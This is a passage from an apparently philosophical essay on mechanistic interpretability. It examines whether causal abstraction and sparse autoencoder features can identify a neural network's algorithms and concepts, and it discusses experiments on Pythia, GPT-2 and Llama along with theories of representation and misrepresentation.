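2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that makes it the network's top answer.
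4. The network is wide and deep enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Given these assumptions, for any algorithm that solves the task, there are translations under which the network matches it perfectly. The match holds for every intervention that uses values some input can produce, either on its own or after earlier interventions of the same kind.

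The proof uses the fact that a single real coordinate can take uncountably many values. With countably many inputs, a layer reaches only countably many states, so $\phi$ can give every state its own value on *every* coordinate. Any one coordinate then identifies the whole state, and the state determines the value of whichever variable of the algorithm we assigned to that coordinate.

A mixture combines a coordinate from one input with the rest from another. The network normally never reaches such a combination by itself, so we are still free to decide where $\phi^{-1}$ sends it. We work out what the algorithm would answer, choose an activation that makes the network give that answer, and send the mixture there. By the third assumption, at least one such activation exists. Because a network's outputs change continuously, there are uncountably many others near it, enough to give each mixture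 its own. Repeating this layer by layer completes the translation.

The network only has to represent different inputs differently and be able to produce every answer. The mapping $\phi$ supplies the rest of the algorithm, just as the mapping supplied the arithmetic in Chalmers's prime tester. Chalmers's requirement that each component occupy a separate physical region would rule out this construction, but it would also rule out the rotation that researchers needed to find the two comparisons in trained networks.

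The assumptions are not very demanding. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, with random weights satisfies the second with probability 1 if it calculates with exact real numbers. The third can fail in theory, since a model might be unable to rank some word in its vocabulary first, but this seems to be rare. A real computer rounds its numbers, so a single coordinate can't hold unlimited information. The theorem therefore applies to an idealised network, and it doesn't establish whether anyone could find such a map in practice.

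### Trying to find the maps

Sutter and colleagues tried to learn these maps. For the non-linear ones, they used a reversible neural network, which can be run backwards. They scored each map by its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new interventions for which the network being studied gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

They first trained a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons on Premack's task, with four numbers describing each object. The network got over 99% of answers right. With linear maps, the algorithm that compares each pair separately fitted noticeably worse in the third layer than in the first two, which looks like evidence about where the network makes the comparisons. With non-linear maps, the fit was nearly perfect in all three layers, so this evidence disappeared.

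The small hand-built network shows why the two kinds of map can disagree. Its output neuron takes a weighted sum of the second hidden layer and answers "no" if the sum is positive. Suppose a linear translation of that layer separated the two comparisons. The weighted sum would then split into a part $a$ from the coordinates for $B_1$ and a part $b$ from all the others. Write $a_1$ for the first part on some input where the first pair matches and $a_0$ on one where it differs, and likewise $b_1$ and $b_0$ for the second pair. The XNOR circuit requires

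$$a_1 + b_1 \leq 0, \quad a_0 + b_0 \leq 0, \quad a_1 + b_0 > 0, \quad a_0 + b_1 > 0$$

Adding the first two inequalities gives $a_1 + a_0 + b_1 + b_0 \leq 0$, but adding the last two makes the same sum greater than 0, so no linear translation can work there. A non-linear one can, because on its inputs the layer reaches only four states, one for each combination of $B_1$ and $B_2$. We can read the combination from the state, change $B_1$, and write in the state for the new combination. But this means calculating the values of the four neurons from $B_1$ and $B_2$, which is the computation the second hidden layer is supposed to perform. The argument applies to any layer that feeds a two-way choice through a weighted sum, and it probably explains the worse fit in Sutter and colleagues' third layer.

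They also tested untrained networks with random weights. On Premack's task, the most complex map reached over 80% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%. The theorem doesn't cover these networks, because they don't solve the task. The networks also don't implement the algorithm by the strict definition, since they give wrong answers without an intervention. But every test trial included an intervention, so the map could supply the right answer.

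The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia, a family of small language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. In a typical prompt, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Only models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task. Yet non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size, though they matched it somewhat less well to the smaller models after training.

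The largest model began to get the task right around step 3,000 of training. A map with eight layers scored nearly perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later. A linear map came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained, and its score followed the model's performance fairly closely during training.

The maps failed in two cases. One algorithm for Premack's task stores a copy of the first object and does everything else in a single step. All the maps scored about 50% on it. The non-linear map never got above 55% even on the 1.28 million examples used to train it, although when trained on only 1,000 examples it could fit them with over 99% accuracy. The hidden states still contained the necessary information, since no two of the 1.28 million inputs produced the same state. But some states that agreed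 on both comparisons were extremely close together. In the third layer, the smallest distance the researchers found between such states was about 0.0003, compared with 0.015 for states that disagreed on a comparison. A map would have to magnify these tiny differences, and theirs probably lacked the capacity. The maps for the more interesting algorithms were learnable, so Geiger and colleagues' statement that Sutter and colleagues found the required interventions strikingly difficult to identify is true only of the copying algorithm.

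In the other failure, the map for the giving task scored poorly when the training and test sentences had no names in common. It had probably learned a lot about particular names and not much about their order.

### Several explanations for one network

Researchers can end up with more than one explanation even without an elaborate map. According to Sutter and colleagues, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) showed that several algorithms can match the same network under intervention, and that one algorithm can match different parts of the same network. Having several matching algorithms can be harmless. The hand-built network, for example, implements both the XNOR circuit and a coarser algorithm that compares only the first pair separately and does the rest in one step. Both descriptions are true, and the coarser one just leaves out a detail. It is more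 worrying if one algorithm implies that the network compares the second pair and another implies that it doesn't, or if one algorithm matches two parts of the network and a researcher reports only one of them.

According to Joshi and colleagues, evidence can at best identify an equivalence class, which is a set of hypotheses that the available interactions with a model can't tell apart. They give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them and weighing them reveals no difference, but a magnet does. Similarly, if removing a circuit changes a behaviour, that is "not yet a unique localisation", because a different experiment might distinguish the circuit from other candidates.

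Studies often lack an experiment that separates a part's causal relevance from its role. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region stops a finch from singing, but after permanent damage to the same region the song comes back. The region's role is therefore smaller than the first experiment suggests, because silencing it also disturbs the circuits downstream. Similarly, when researchers remove some of a language model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, later components partly compensate, by amounts that vary with the input. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a part is supposed to perform, then predicting which downstream quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave alone.

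This is good advice that uses only causal evidence, and it would expose many bad explanations of real networks. But it can't help with $\mathcal{M}^*$, where the results of all the experiments are already known.

### The dispute over subspaces

Linear maps also have problems. Researchers commonly look for a good rotation with distributed alignment search, which trains the rotation until interchange interventions have the effects that the algorithm predicts. In 2023 Makelov, Lange and colleagues argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that interventions on a direction or subspace found this way can create an illusion. The behaviour changes as predicted because the intervention has activated a parallel pathway, even though the subspace doesn't normally control the behaviour.

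Two neurons are enough to see how this could happen. Suppose $n_1$ is 1 when a sentence is about France and 0 otherwise, but nothing in the network reads it. Suppose $n_2$ is 0 on every input, but would change the answer if it were ever active. Swapping either neuron's value between two inputs does nothing. Now swap the activity along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, taking the value from an input about France, with activations $(1, 0)$, and inserting it into one that isn't, with activations $(0, 0)$. The value along $v$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$, so the new activations are

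$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0.5,\ 0.5)$$

Now $n_2$ is active and the answer changes. In normal operation no information about France reaches the answer, but the intervention makes it look as if the network stores "France" along $v$ and uses it. The value along $v$ came from a real input, but no input produces the combination $(0.5, 0.5)$. Interchange interventions guard against impossible values of a single variable, but they can still create impossible combinations of values.

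Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that such illusions may result from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether something is an illusion depends on the definition of causation. (Geiger also co-wrote the paper they were answering.) In the example, setting the activity along $v$ changes the answer, so $v$ is a cause under a definition that requires only this. People who call the result an illusion want to know what the network does when nobody intervenes. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald made the same point about definitions in 2025.

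Even after the reply, the worry remained that these methods add something to the network that wasn't there. Sutter and colleagues cite two works that got better-than-chance scores from random models. In their own experiments, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so even a rotation may itself learn part of the task.

### Restricting the maps

An obvious response is to allow only linear maps, which excludes the translation of $\mathcal{M}^*$ and the constructions in Sutter and colleagues' proof. But linearity is not a causal criterion. A rotation and a highly contrived map can both preserve every causal relation, and the preference for rotations comes from a hypothesis about how networks store information. There is a decent causal argument for this hypothesis, since a layer usually begins by taking weighted sums of its input activations and can therefore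 extract information stored along a direction in one step.

But the hypothesis could be false of some networks, as it was for the recurrent networks that stored symbols in nested layers. Geiger and colleagues also mention a model trained on the board game Othello. One group reported that it represented the board non-linearly, but later work found that a linear readout was possible. Sutter and colleagues see a risk of circularity, because the success of a method that assumes linear storage can't show that storage is linear. They lean towards believing in linear storage because the linear map's score rose along with the model's performance, but they admit that they can't formalize this intuition.

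A simplicity requirement is more flexible, since it allows a non-linear map if the gain in accuracy justifies the extra complexity. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same debate about probes, small classifiers trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful enough probe can memorise the answers. Researchers proposed testing probes on control tasks, plotting their accuracy against their complexity, and measuring how briefly the result can be described, but never agreed on the right trade-off.

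The Pythia model needed simpler and simpler maps as it learned the task, which is some reason to prefer simple maps. Geiger and colleagues add that trained networks and people both tend to learn in ways that amount to compressing their experience, so simple algorithms are also more likely. If so, simplicity is evidence about what training produces, but it isn't part of the causal match itself. The translation of $\mathcal{M}^*$ is very simple because it adds only one gate, but the XNOR circuit has only three, and the added gate compares the second pair. Counting gates won't reveal whether a map performs part of the computation that we want to credit to the network, so we have to ask that separately.

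That suggests a restriction to natural variables, meaning those that are part of how the system works. In $\mathcal{M}^*$, nothing responds to $\mathrm{XNOR}(D_1, D_2)$, because the only gate further along copies $D_2$. This is in a sense a causal objection, but once we translate $\mathcal{M}^*$ into the variables $B_1$ and $B_2$, $C$ responds to both of them. To say that $C$ *really* responds to $D_2$, we have to privilege the original wiring over other descriptions of the system. I think most engineers would do so without hesitation, but Geiger and colleagues are right that this requires more than a theory of causation built only on interventions.

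Some philosophers would restrict implementation by appealing to content instead. If we knew independently what each state represented, we could reject any map that conflicted with those contents. This may be reasonable for other purposes, but it can't help someone justify a feature's label by showing that the feature implements part of a computation, because they would need to know what the feature means before they could establish what it implements.

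Success on new inputs is the most promising restriction. Huang and colleagues (2025), as reported by Geiger and colleagues, used only linear translations. They showed that locating a model's causal variables helps predict its behaviour on variants of a task where other prediction methods can fail. Suppose a model can judge whether a price lies between two numbers, and we switch the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. The model should still succeed if it fits the new price into the algorithm it already uses, and we can look inside the model to check whether it does.

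Part of this is a causal criterion, because claiming that a network implements an algorithm on all sentences of some kind includes claiming what it would do on sentences nobody has tried. The map for the giving task failed on new names, so it does not work for names in general. But the contrived maps in the theorem work on every input, so in principle no new input could rule them out. New inputs can rule out a map learned from a limited sample, but requiring that a map be learnable in this way adds to the causal criterion a condition about how we find explanations. The new inputs also have to differ enough from the sample. Sutter and colleagues' maps passed tests on new examples of the familiar kind, even in random models.

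### Is a contrived match still implementation?

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep their definition. On their view, the results show the precise sense in which a network implements any given algorithm for its task, and we can read the proof as a method for controlling the network in that algorithm's terms. The control is modular, because the interventions always let us change one variable of the algorithm without changing the others. They find it hard to imagine what more we could demand if we only wanted to explain one fixed pattern of behaviour in one system at one time.

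They add that we nearly always want more than that. We see a small sample of what a system does and want to predict the rest, including how the system will change with further training. Tasks such as summarising a text also have no exact boundaries. A contrived match is a poor explanation for these purposes.

The control their definition guarantees is less impressive than it sounds, because in the theorem's construction, whoever intervenes has to work out the algorithm's answer and then write in a state that produces it. Someone who can write any state into a layer could already make the network give any answer, even without an algorithm in mind.

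The permissive definition also makes it much harder to infer a network's concepts from the algorithms it implements. Suppose a network has the concept of sameness if it implements an algorithm with a variable for sameness. Then every network that satisfies the five assumptions for Premack's task has the concept, including one that solved the task by memorising answers. Each of these networks would also have any other concept that someone could work into an algorithm for the task. Researchers who want to say that one network has the concept and another lacks it therefore need something beyond the causal match that makes one match a better explanation than another.

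## Do the features found by sparse autoencoders belong to the network or to the method?

Sutter and colleagues could match a network to almost any algorithm because their maps defined the network's variables to suit the algorithm. An SAE defines variables before anyone has proposed an algorithm. If its features were the network's own working parts, researchers could require an algorithm's variables to correspond to them, and most contrived matches would fail. The features would also be the obvious states to assign content to.

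This only works if there is one right list of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a list canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that none of its features can be divided into smaller ones. Some researchers had conjectured that a large enough sparse autoencoder would find such a list.

### Changing only the random seed

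Training an SAE starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M, changing only the seed. Each SAE had 32,768 entries and was trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order. Paulo and Belrose then paired the entries of one SAE with those of the other so that paired directions were as similar as possible on average, measuring similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.

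An entry counted as shared if its reading direction $w_i$ and its writing direction $d_i$ both matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of entries met this criterion, and 30% did in SAEs with about 131,000 entries trained on the larger Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the entries in each had no counterpart in the other eight.

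Entries without a counterpart can still look meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, scoring 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of about 0.10 to it and fired on fragments of longer, often non-English words. A researcher who trained only the second SAE might never have thought to look for the Supreme Court feature.

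How consistently features recur across SAEs also depends on the type of SAE. Many recent SAEs use a design called TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active entries and sets the rest to zero. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on a middle layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 entries and 64 active at a time. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning that a similar direction appeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, appearing in at most 5%. With the older design, which penalises activity, 81% were stable and only 0.3% unstable at a similar level of activity. But the older SAEs accounted for 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK.

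With more training, the unstable share of features fell, then levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens. The unstable features affect GPT-2's predictions less than their number suggests. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted features from the SAE's reconstruction and ran the rest of GPT-2 on the result. Deleting unstable features changed the predictions much less than deleting stable ones, even though they deleted four times as many unstable features to make up for those features' lower activity.

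That is decent evidence that stable features capture something the network depends on. It doesn't show that the network divides its activity the way an SAE does, since the SAE's training objective could produce the same artificial units from every seed.

### How the objective can create units

Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes with a method they call stitching. They took single entries from an SAE with 1,536 entries, trained on GPT-2, and added them to one with 768. Adding an entry improves the reconstruction if it represents something new, and worsens it if the smaller SAE already covers what it represents, because the reconstruction then includes the same thing twice. Of the 1,536 entries, 657 had no close match in the smaller SAE, including one that fired on the phrase "make sure", and adding such entries tended to improve the reconstruction. The researchers found new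 entries at every step up to an SAE with 12,288 entries, so the smaller SAEs were incomplete.

Other entries in the larger SAEs each resembled several entries in the smaller ones, as though training had merged them. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six entries can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. With nine entries, it can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one.

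The training objective favours the nine combined entries. Suppose the network stores "blue" and "square" along perpendicular directions $c$ and $s$ of length one, so that its activation for a blue square is $c + s$. Separate entries reconstruct this perfectly with activity 1 each, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single entry along $(c+s)/\sqrt{2}$ also reconstructs it perfectly, with activity $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. An SAE with spare entries will therefore tend to learn "blue square" even if the network always handles colour and shape separately, and SAEs trained from different seeds could easily agree on this.

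To look for such mergers, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first. The meta-SAE had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to reconstruct each of the first SAE's 49,152 directions. It split a direction labelled "Albert Einstein" into directions for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of the parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five in 73% of cases, where chance is 20%. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. A meta-SAE is also still an SAE, so we have no more reason to think that "scientist" is one of the network's own units than that "Einstein" is.

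### A network that draws animals

In an imaginary network, we can stipulate what the units are. Suppose one draws whatever animal someone asks for. Its first thirty layers reduce the meaning of the request to fifty variables, such as size, furriness and tail length, and the next thirty layers draw the picture using only these variables. If we train an SAE on the drawing layers, with requests for many more than fifty kinds of animal, it may well return features for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger SAE might add "fat giraffe", even though the drawing layers have no unit for giraffes.

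The arithmetic is the same as for blue squares, but the difference is larger. If all fifty variables have the value 1 and lie along perpendicular directions, the penalty is $50\lambda$ for representing them separately and $\sqrt{50}\,\lambda$, or about $7\lambda$, for using a single entry for that animal. A TopK SAE that allows 32 active entries couldn't represent all fifty separately even if that were the better solution.

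Steering would not reveal the mistake. Turning up the "giraffe" entry moves all fifty variables towards the settings for a giraffe, so the network would draw something more like a giraffe, as we would expect from the label. The Golden Gate Bridge feature passed a test of this kind. To discover the real variables, we would have to change furriness alone and get a furry giraffe, or choose settings that fit a unicorn. The network would draw the unicorn even if its training data contained none and its first thirty layers could never have produced those settings.

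Defenders of SAEs can accept all this and deny that language models resemble the animal-drawing network. A language model can perform a huge number of tasks but performs roughly one at a time. Furriness is irrelevant when it is parsing Latin, for example. Even variables that are always active together within one task are therefore rarely active overall, and SAEs are designed to find rarely active variables. The dictionary also has to cover every task, which leaves too few entries to use a thousand on kinds of animal. An SAE may do better with fifty entries for the variables that the network actually uses.

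I think this is a good reply to the objection that SAEs must miss the real variables. But the result then depends on the balance between the pressure for few active entries and the shortage of room in the dictionary, both of which the researcher sets. Leask and colleagues' "Einstein" example suggests that enlarging the dictionary can shift this balance towards merged units, even though the network stays the same.

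### Features in networks that have learned nothing

In the animal example, the SAE could find a giraffe feature because the requests fell into kinds, regardless of what the network did with them. The obvious check is to train SAEs on a network with random weights, which has learned no concepts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For 100 sampled features per SAE, another language model explained what made each feature fire, then used that explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the feature.

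In many settings the explanations scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. The difference between them was larger for the smallest models. Scores dropped to around chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so the network had no consistent information about which token it was processing.

A short calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the network's input is already a combination $Dz$ of a few entries from some dictionary $D$, where $z$ lists how active each entry is. A layer that multiplies this input by a random matrix $W$ produces $W(Dz) = (WD)z$. The output is still a combination of a few entries, now from the dictionary $WD$, with the same activities, so an SAE may recover $z$ although $W$ contributed nothing to it. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, but Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments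 that small random networks could preserve this sparse structure and perhaps add to it.

In random networks, the features mostly fired on one word or a few words in every layer, while in trained networks they covered more varied words in later layers. One feature from a random network fired on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, and was automatically explained as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Heap and colleagues conclude only that high average scores do not prove that SAEs find anything real in trained models.

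Checking whether features recur across seeds better separates trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a random GPT-2, most of the stable features disappeared, although explanations could still score highly. This is slightly at odds with the idea that random layers simply pass on structure in the text, since we might expect that structure to appear under every seed. Still, it suggests that stable features in a trained network depend a good deal on its training.

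### Subspaces and curves

Unstable features may also be fragments of something stable. Suppose part of a network's activity lies in a three-dimensional space, and one SAE has entries along its axes, $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. Another has entries along

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2)$$

These are also perpendicular and of length one. The largest cosine between an entry in one list and an entry in the other is $2/3$, so by the 0.7 rule the SAEs have no feature in common. But both lists span exactly the same space, and we can rewrite any point from one in terms of the other. (An SAE's activities can't be negative, so a real one would need more entries to cover the whole space.)

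Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. A simple classifier trained to recognise one SAE's unstable features from their directions did nearly as well on SAEs with other seeds. The space that best fitted one SAE's unstable features also fitted those of others well. They then built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly from every seed, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers had put those 20 features in the data themselves, so a feature's instability doesn't prove that the network lacks it.

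The subspaces in GPT-2 were far larger than a plane. By the researchers' measure, the unstable features took up around 60% of the available dimensions and the stable ones 80%. Two subspaces that large would overlap a good deal anyway, and neither could plausibly stand for a single concept. Gerasimov and colleagues also say that mixing within shared subspaces may not explain every unstable feature.

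In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found smaller structures with recognisable shapes. In a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, activations for the days of the week lay around a loop, and those for temperatures, years and colours formed curves or curved surfaces, with similar values close together. They call these structures manifolds, though they admit that the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope". When they moved the activation from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday", the model's output probabilities changed smoothly.

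This shows that position on the loop affects behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the curve itself matters. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle, a straight line between neighbouring days would never be further from the circle than about 10% of its radius. A step from Monday to Thursday is a better test, because the straight line passes near the centre while the curve runs through Tuesday and Wednesday.

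SAEs broke these shapes into pieces. In the case of calendar years, most SAEs had some features that fired on every tenth year, tracking the last digit, and others that carried information about the decade. They used many more features than a shape had dimensions, and the features overlapped a lot. Bhalla and colleagues think this can explain why SAEs trained with different seeds disagree, because there are many equally good ways to cover a loop with features. It could also explain why steering with one feature often works badly, since pushing hard along a "Wednesday" direction moves the activation straight out from the loop instead of around it.

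### What a label can be attached to

A single SAE feature is still a reasonable vehicle if it recurs across seeds and dictionary sizes and if interventions on it change behaviour in ways that a rival choice of units would not predict. Without such checks, its label describes one trained dictionary as much as it describes the network. In *From Found to Designed*, Shani (2026) takes the seed results as a reason to build explicit concepts into language models instead of looking for them afterwards. This might settle which states to look at in future models, but it doesn't help with existing ones.

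A label can also apply to a combination of features. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as the set of inputs it applies to, and a feature as the set of inputs that activate it. By this standard, a feature that fires on both tigers and cars is not a tiger feature, but requiring a second feature to be active as well may exclude the cars. This cannot always work with ReLU features, because each of them fires on one side of a flat boundary. If a car lies directly between two tigers in activation space, any combination of features that includes both tigers must also include the car. Even when a combination picks out exactly the right inputs, the network may never use it as a unit.

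A feature that is a subspace or a curve needs a different kind of label. The vehicle for "Wednesday" is then activity in a region where one position means Wednesday and another means Thursday, rather than a switch that is on or off. The natural label for the region is "day of the week". This suits concepts that belong to an ordered family, and it makes sense of swaps such as "spider" for "ant", which replace one value with another. It is less clear what family "Golden Gate Bridge" would belong to, or what would lie next to it. No short label will fit a subspace as large as the unstable ones in GPT-2.

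For a causal account of concepts, the best candidate for a vehicle is whatever state fills a certain role in a circuit, where the role is defined by how the rest of the network uses that state. In the animal-drawing network, tail length is a vehicle because the later layers use it to draw tails, while "giraffe" isn't one because no layer uses it separately. Directions, subspaces and curves are then hypotheses about which state fills the role. The experiment with Spanish passages showed that a label for a role has to include the task. Identifying vehicles by their roles also still faces the problem of contrived maps, because which states the later layers count as using depends on which redescriptions of the network we allow.

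## How do causal accounts get from an internal state to a concept?

Even if researchers agree on which internal state of a network to study and which computation it takes part in, and nobody suspects a contrived map, they still don't know what the state means. In the XNOR circuit, the psychologist and the engineer agreed about everything $B_2$ does but disagreed about whether it records matching faces or the parity of two bits. Getting from a causal role to a content, and then to a concept, requires a further principle.

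### Inheriting the content of a variable

Geiger and colleagues look for such a principle in the case of a three-year-old who solves Premack's task. If we explain her success by saying that she carries out the XNOR circuit, we imply that something in her head means roughly "those two faces have the same expression". Their account of how it comes to mean this has four steps:

1. The inputs and outputs of the algorithm already have contents. $A_3$ and $A_4$ stand for the expressions of the two faces, and $C$ for the answer.
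2. An internal variable gets its content from its place between the inputs and the outputs.
3. The system implements the algorithm, so some state of the system corresponds to the variable.
4. That state inherits the variable's content.

We can work through the second step for $B_2$. Let 1 stand for a smile and 0 for a frown. $B_2$ is 1 exactly when $A_3$ and $A_4$ are equal, so it is 1 exactly when both faces smile or both frown. The contents of the inputs, together with the gate, determine when $B_2$ is correct. The psychologist and the engineer disagree about $B_2$ because they disagree about the inputs. But even if both agree that the inputs are faces, "the faces match" and "the number of smiling faces is even" are true in exactly the same cases, and the four steps give no reason to choose one over the other.

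How general the content is depends on what else the system can do. If the child can tell an arrow pointing up from one pointing down, she should be able to use the same circuit on pairs of arrows. If she can't, Geiger and colleagues would say that the state represents sameness only within a limited domain. This matters for concepts in particular because a concept has to be reusable.

Inheritance also depends on which claims of implementation we accept. In the second circuit for Premack's task, which implements the first only under a translation, Geiger and colleagues can't find a set of states that means "the two shapes are the same", so they suggest thinking of the vehicle as an operation on the circuit. It is hard to see how the circuit could represent something with an operation that nobody performs. Inheritance is more convincing when the vehicle is a state the system actually enters,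 as in the hand-built network.

### Information, use and error

Geiger and colleagues check the inherited content against three criteria. These come from Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, where the aim was to turn widely accepted philosophical conditions into experiments on language models. A state represents a property if:

1. it carries information about the property,
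2. the system uses that information to perform its task, and
3. the state can misrepresent the property.

Harding describes these as building blocks for a theory of representation, without claiming that they are necessary and sufficient.

The first criterion uses mutual information. If $Z$ is the property and $h$ the state, then

$$I(Z; h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If all sixteen inputs to the XNOR circuit are equally likely, the faces match half the time, so $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. $B_2$ removes all of that uncertainty and carries 1 bit. The final answer $C$ carries nothing about the faces, because it is equally likely to be "yes" whether or not they match. But if the shapes in the first pair match 90% of the time, $C$ agrees with $B_2$ 90% of the time and carries about 0.53 bits. Information therefore depends on which inputs the system meets,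 and Harding defines it relative to a task for this reason. In a real network, researchers can't calculate $H(Z \mid h)$ directly, but the average error of a probe trained to predict $Z$ from $h$ gives an upper limit on it. A good probe therefore guarantees a minimum amount of information.

To test the second criterion, Harding proposes erasing the information about one property while leaving everything else unchanged. If the output gets worse, the system was using that information. But it is hard to leave everything else unchanged. Suppose a language model has to fill in the verb in "The man with the children ___ at us" and correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". We erase its information about which nouns are singular, and "waves" is no longer more probable. The model may have been using that information, or the erasure may have disrupted its analysis of the whole sentence.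 Harding therefore requires probes for all other properties to give nearly the same predictions as before.

If we take this requirement literally, no intervention on $B_2$ could satisfy it. Any probe for "the faces match" is also a probe for "the number of smiling faces is even", so we can't erase one and preserve the other. Harding expects researchers to relax the requirement in practice. Here they would have to decide beforehand that the two descriptions refer to the same property, or that only one of them is a serious candidate. After that, $B_2$ passes easily, because changing it always changes the answer.

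Geiger and colleagues also give an example of how $B_2$ could misrepresent. If both faces are smiling and we set $B_2$ to 0, its value is false, and the circuit gives the wrong answer. Harding's test instead moves a state towards the truth to see whether the output improves. For example, if the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb, pushing the relevant state towards "noun" should make the model more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

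This test fails when two errors cancel out. Suppose both pairs match, but someone has set both $B_1$ and $B_2$ to 0. The circuit compares two zeros and correctly answers "yes". If we correct only $B_2$, the circuit compares a 0 with a 1, and the answer becomes wrong. By Harding's definition, $B_2$ was not misrepresenting anything, although its value was false. So we can't define misrepresentation by whether correcting a value improves the output, although an improved output is good evidence of it.

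Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives a similar list but leaves out the third criterion. A state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state is part of the mechanism behind the behaviour. Yetman says "robust" instead of "successful" because someone who always reads a map of Toronto with the compass reversed will reliably get lost, but is still using a map. Under these conditions, a state need not represent everything it carries information about. The map also carries information about the ink available at the factory, but the traveller does nothing related to ink, so the map doesn't represent the ink.

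To apply this, we need to know what the behaviour is related to. When a language model writes "Paris", its behaviour could be related to the city or only to the word. Yetman deliberately leaves open whether language models represent the world or only text, and whether any of their representations are concepts.

### Errors that nobody induced

Unless someone interferes with it, $B_2$ always correctly indicates whether its two inputs are equal. Trained networks, however, make mistakes without interference. Geiger and colleagues consider one that nearly implements the XNOR circuit but treats some pair of different inputs as equal.

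To make this concrete, suppose there are ten facial expressions and therefore 100 ordered pairs. The network goes into its "match" state for all ten matching pairs, and also when one face has a smirk and the other a grin. We can describe it with the original circuit or with one that has this exception built in:

| | Original circuit | Circuit with the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the state | The faces match | The faces match, or one smirks and the other grins |
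| Pairs on which the circuit predicts the state | 98 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| The network's state for a smirk and a grin | False | True |

By the strict definition of implementation, the network implements the second circuit, so its state is never false. We can say that the network misrepresents the smirk and the grin only if we prefer the first circuit, which is less accurate. Geiger and colleagues conclude that this holds for internal states in general, as long as their content comes mainly from their causal role.

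They suggest two reasons for preferring the first circuit. One is that it is simpler, and simpler algorithms may better predict what the network will do elsewhere. The other is that the larger system may treat its wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it, in which case the original circuit describes an ideal that the network is moving towards. A tendency to correct errors is at least a causal fact about the system, but a network that has finished training may no longer have one. And simplicity doesn't obviously make one of two contents the true one.

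We have assumed that the output has a content, but this does not settle which circuit to choose. If the shapes match and the faces are a smirk and a grin, the network answers "yes", which is false on either circuit. The circuits differ in where they locate the mistake. On the first, the state is false and the rest of the network processes it correctly. On the second, the state is true, but the rest of the network wrongly uses "match, or smirk and grin" as if it meant "match". Both descriptions predict the same activations and the same results for every intervention.

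*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue written for interpretability researchers, gives the example of a state that fires on horses and also on a cow seen at night. We want to say that the state means "horse" and is wrong about the cow. But if it means whatever it correlates with, it means "horse, or cow at night" and is right both times. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

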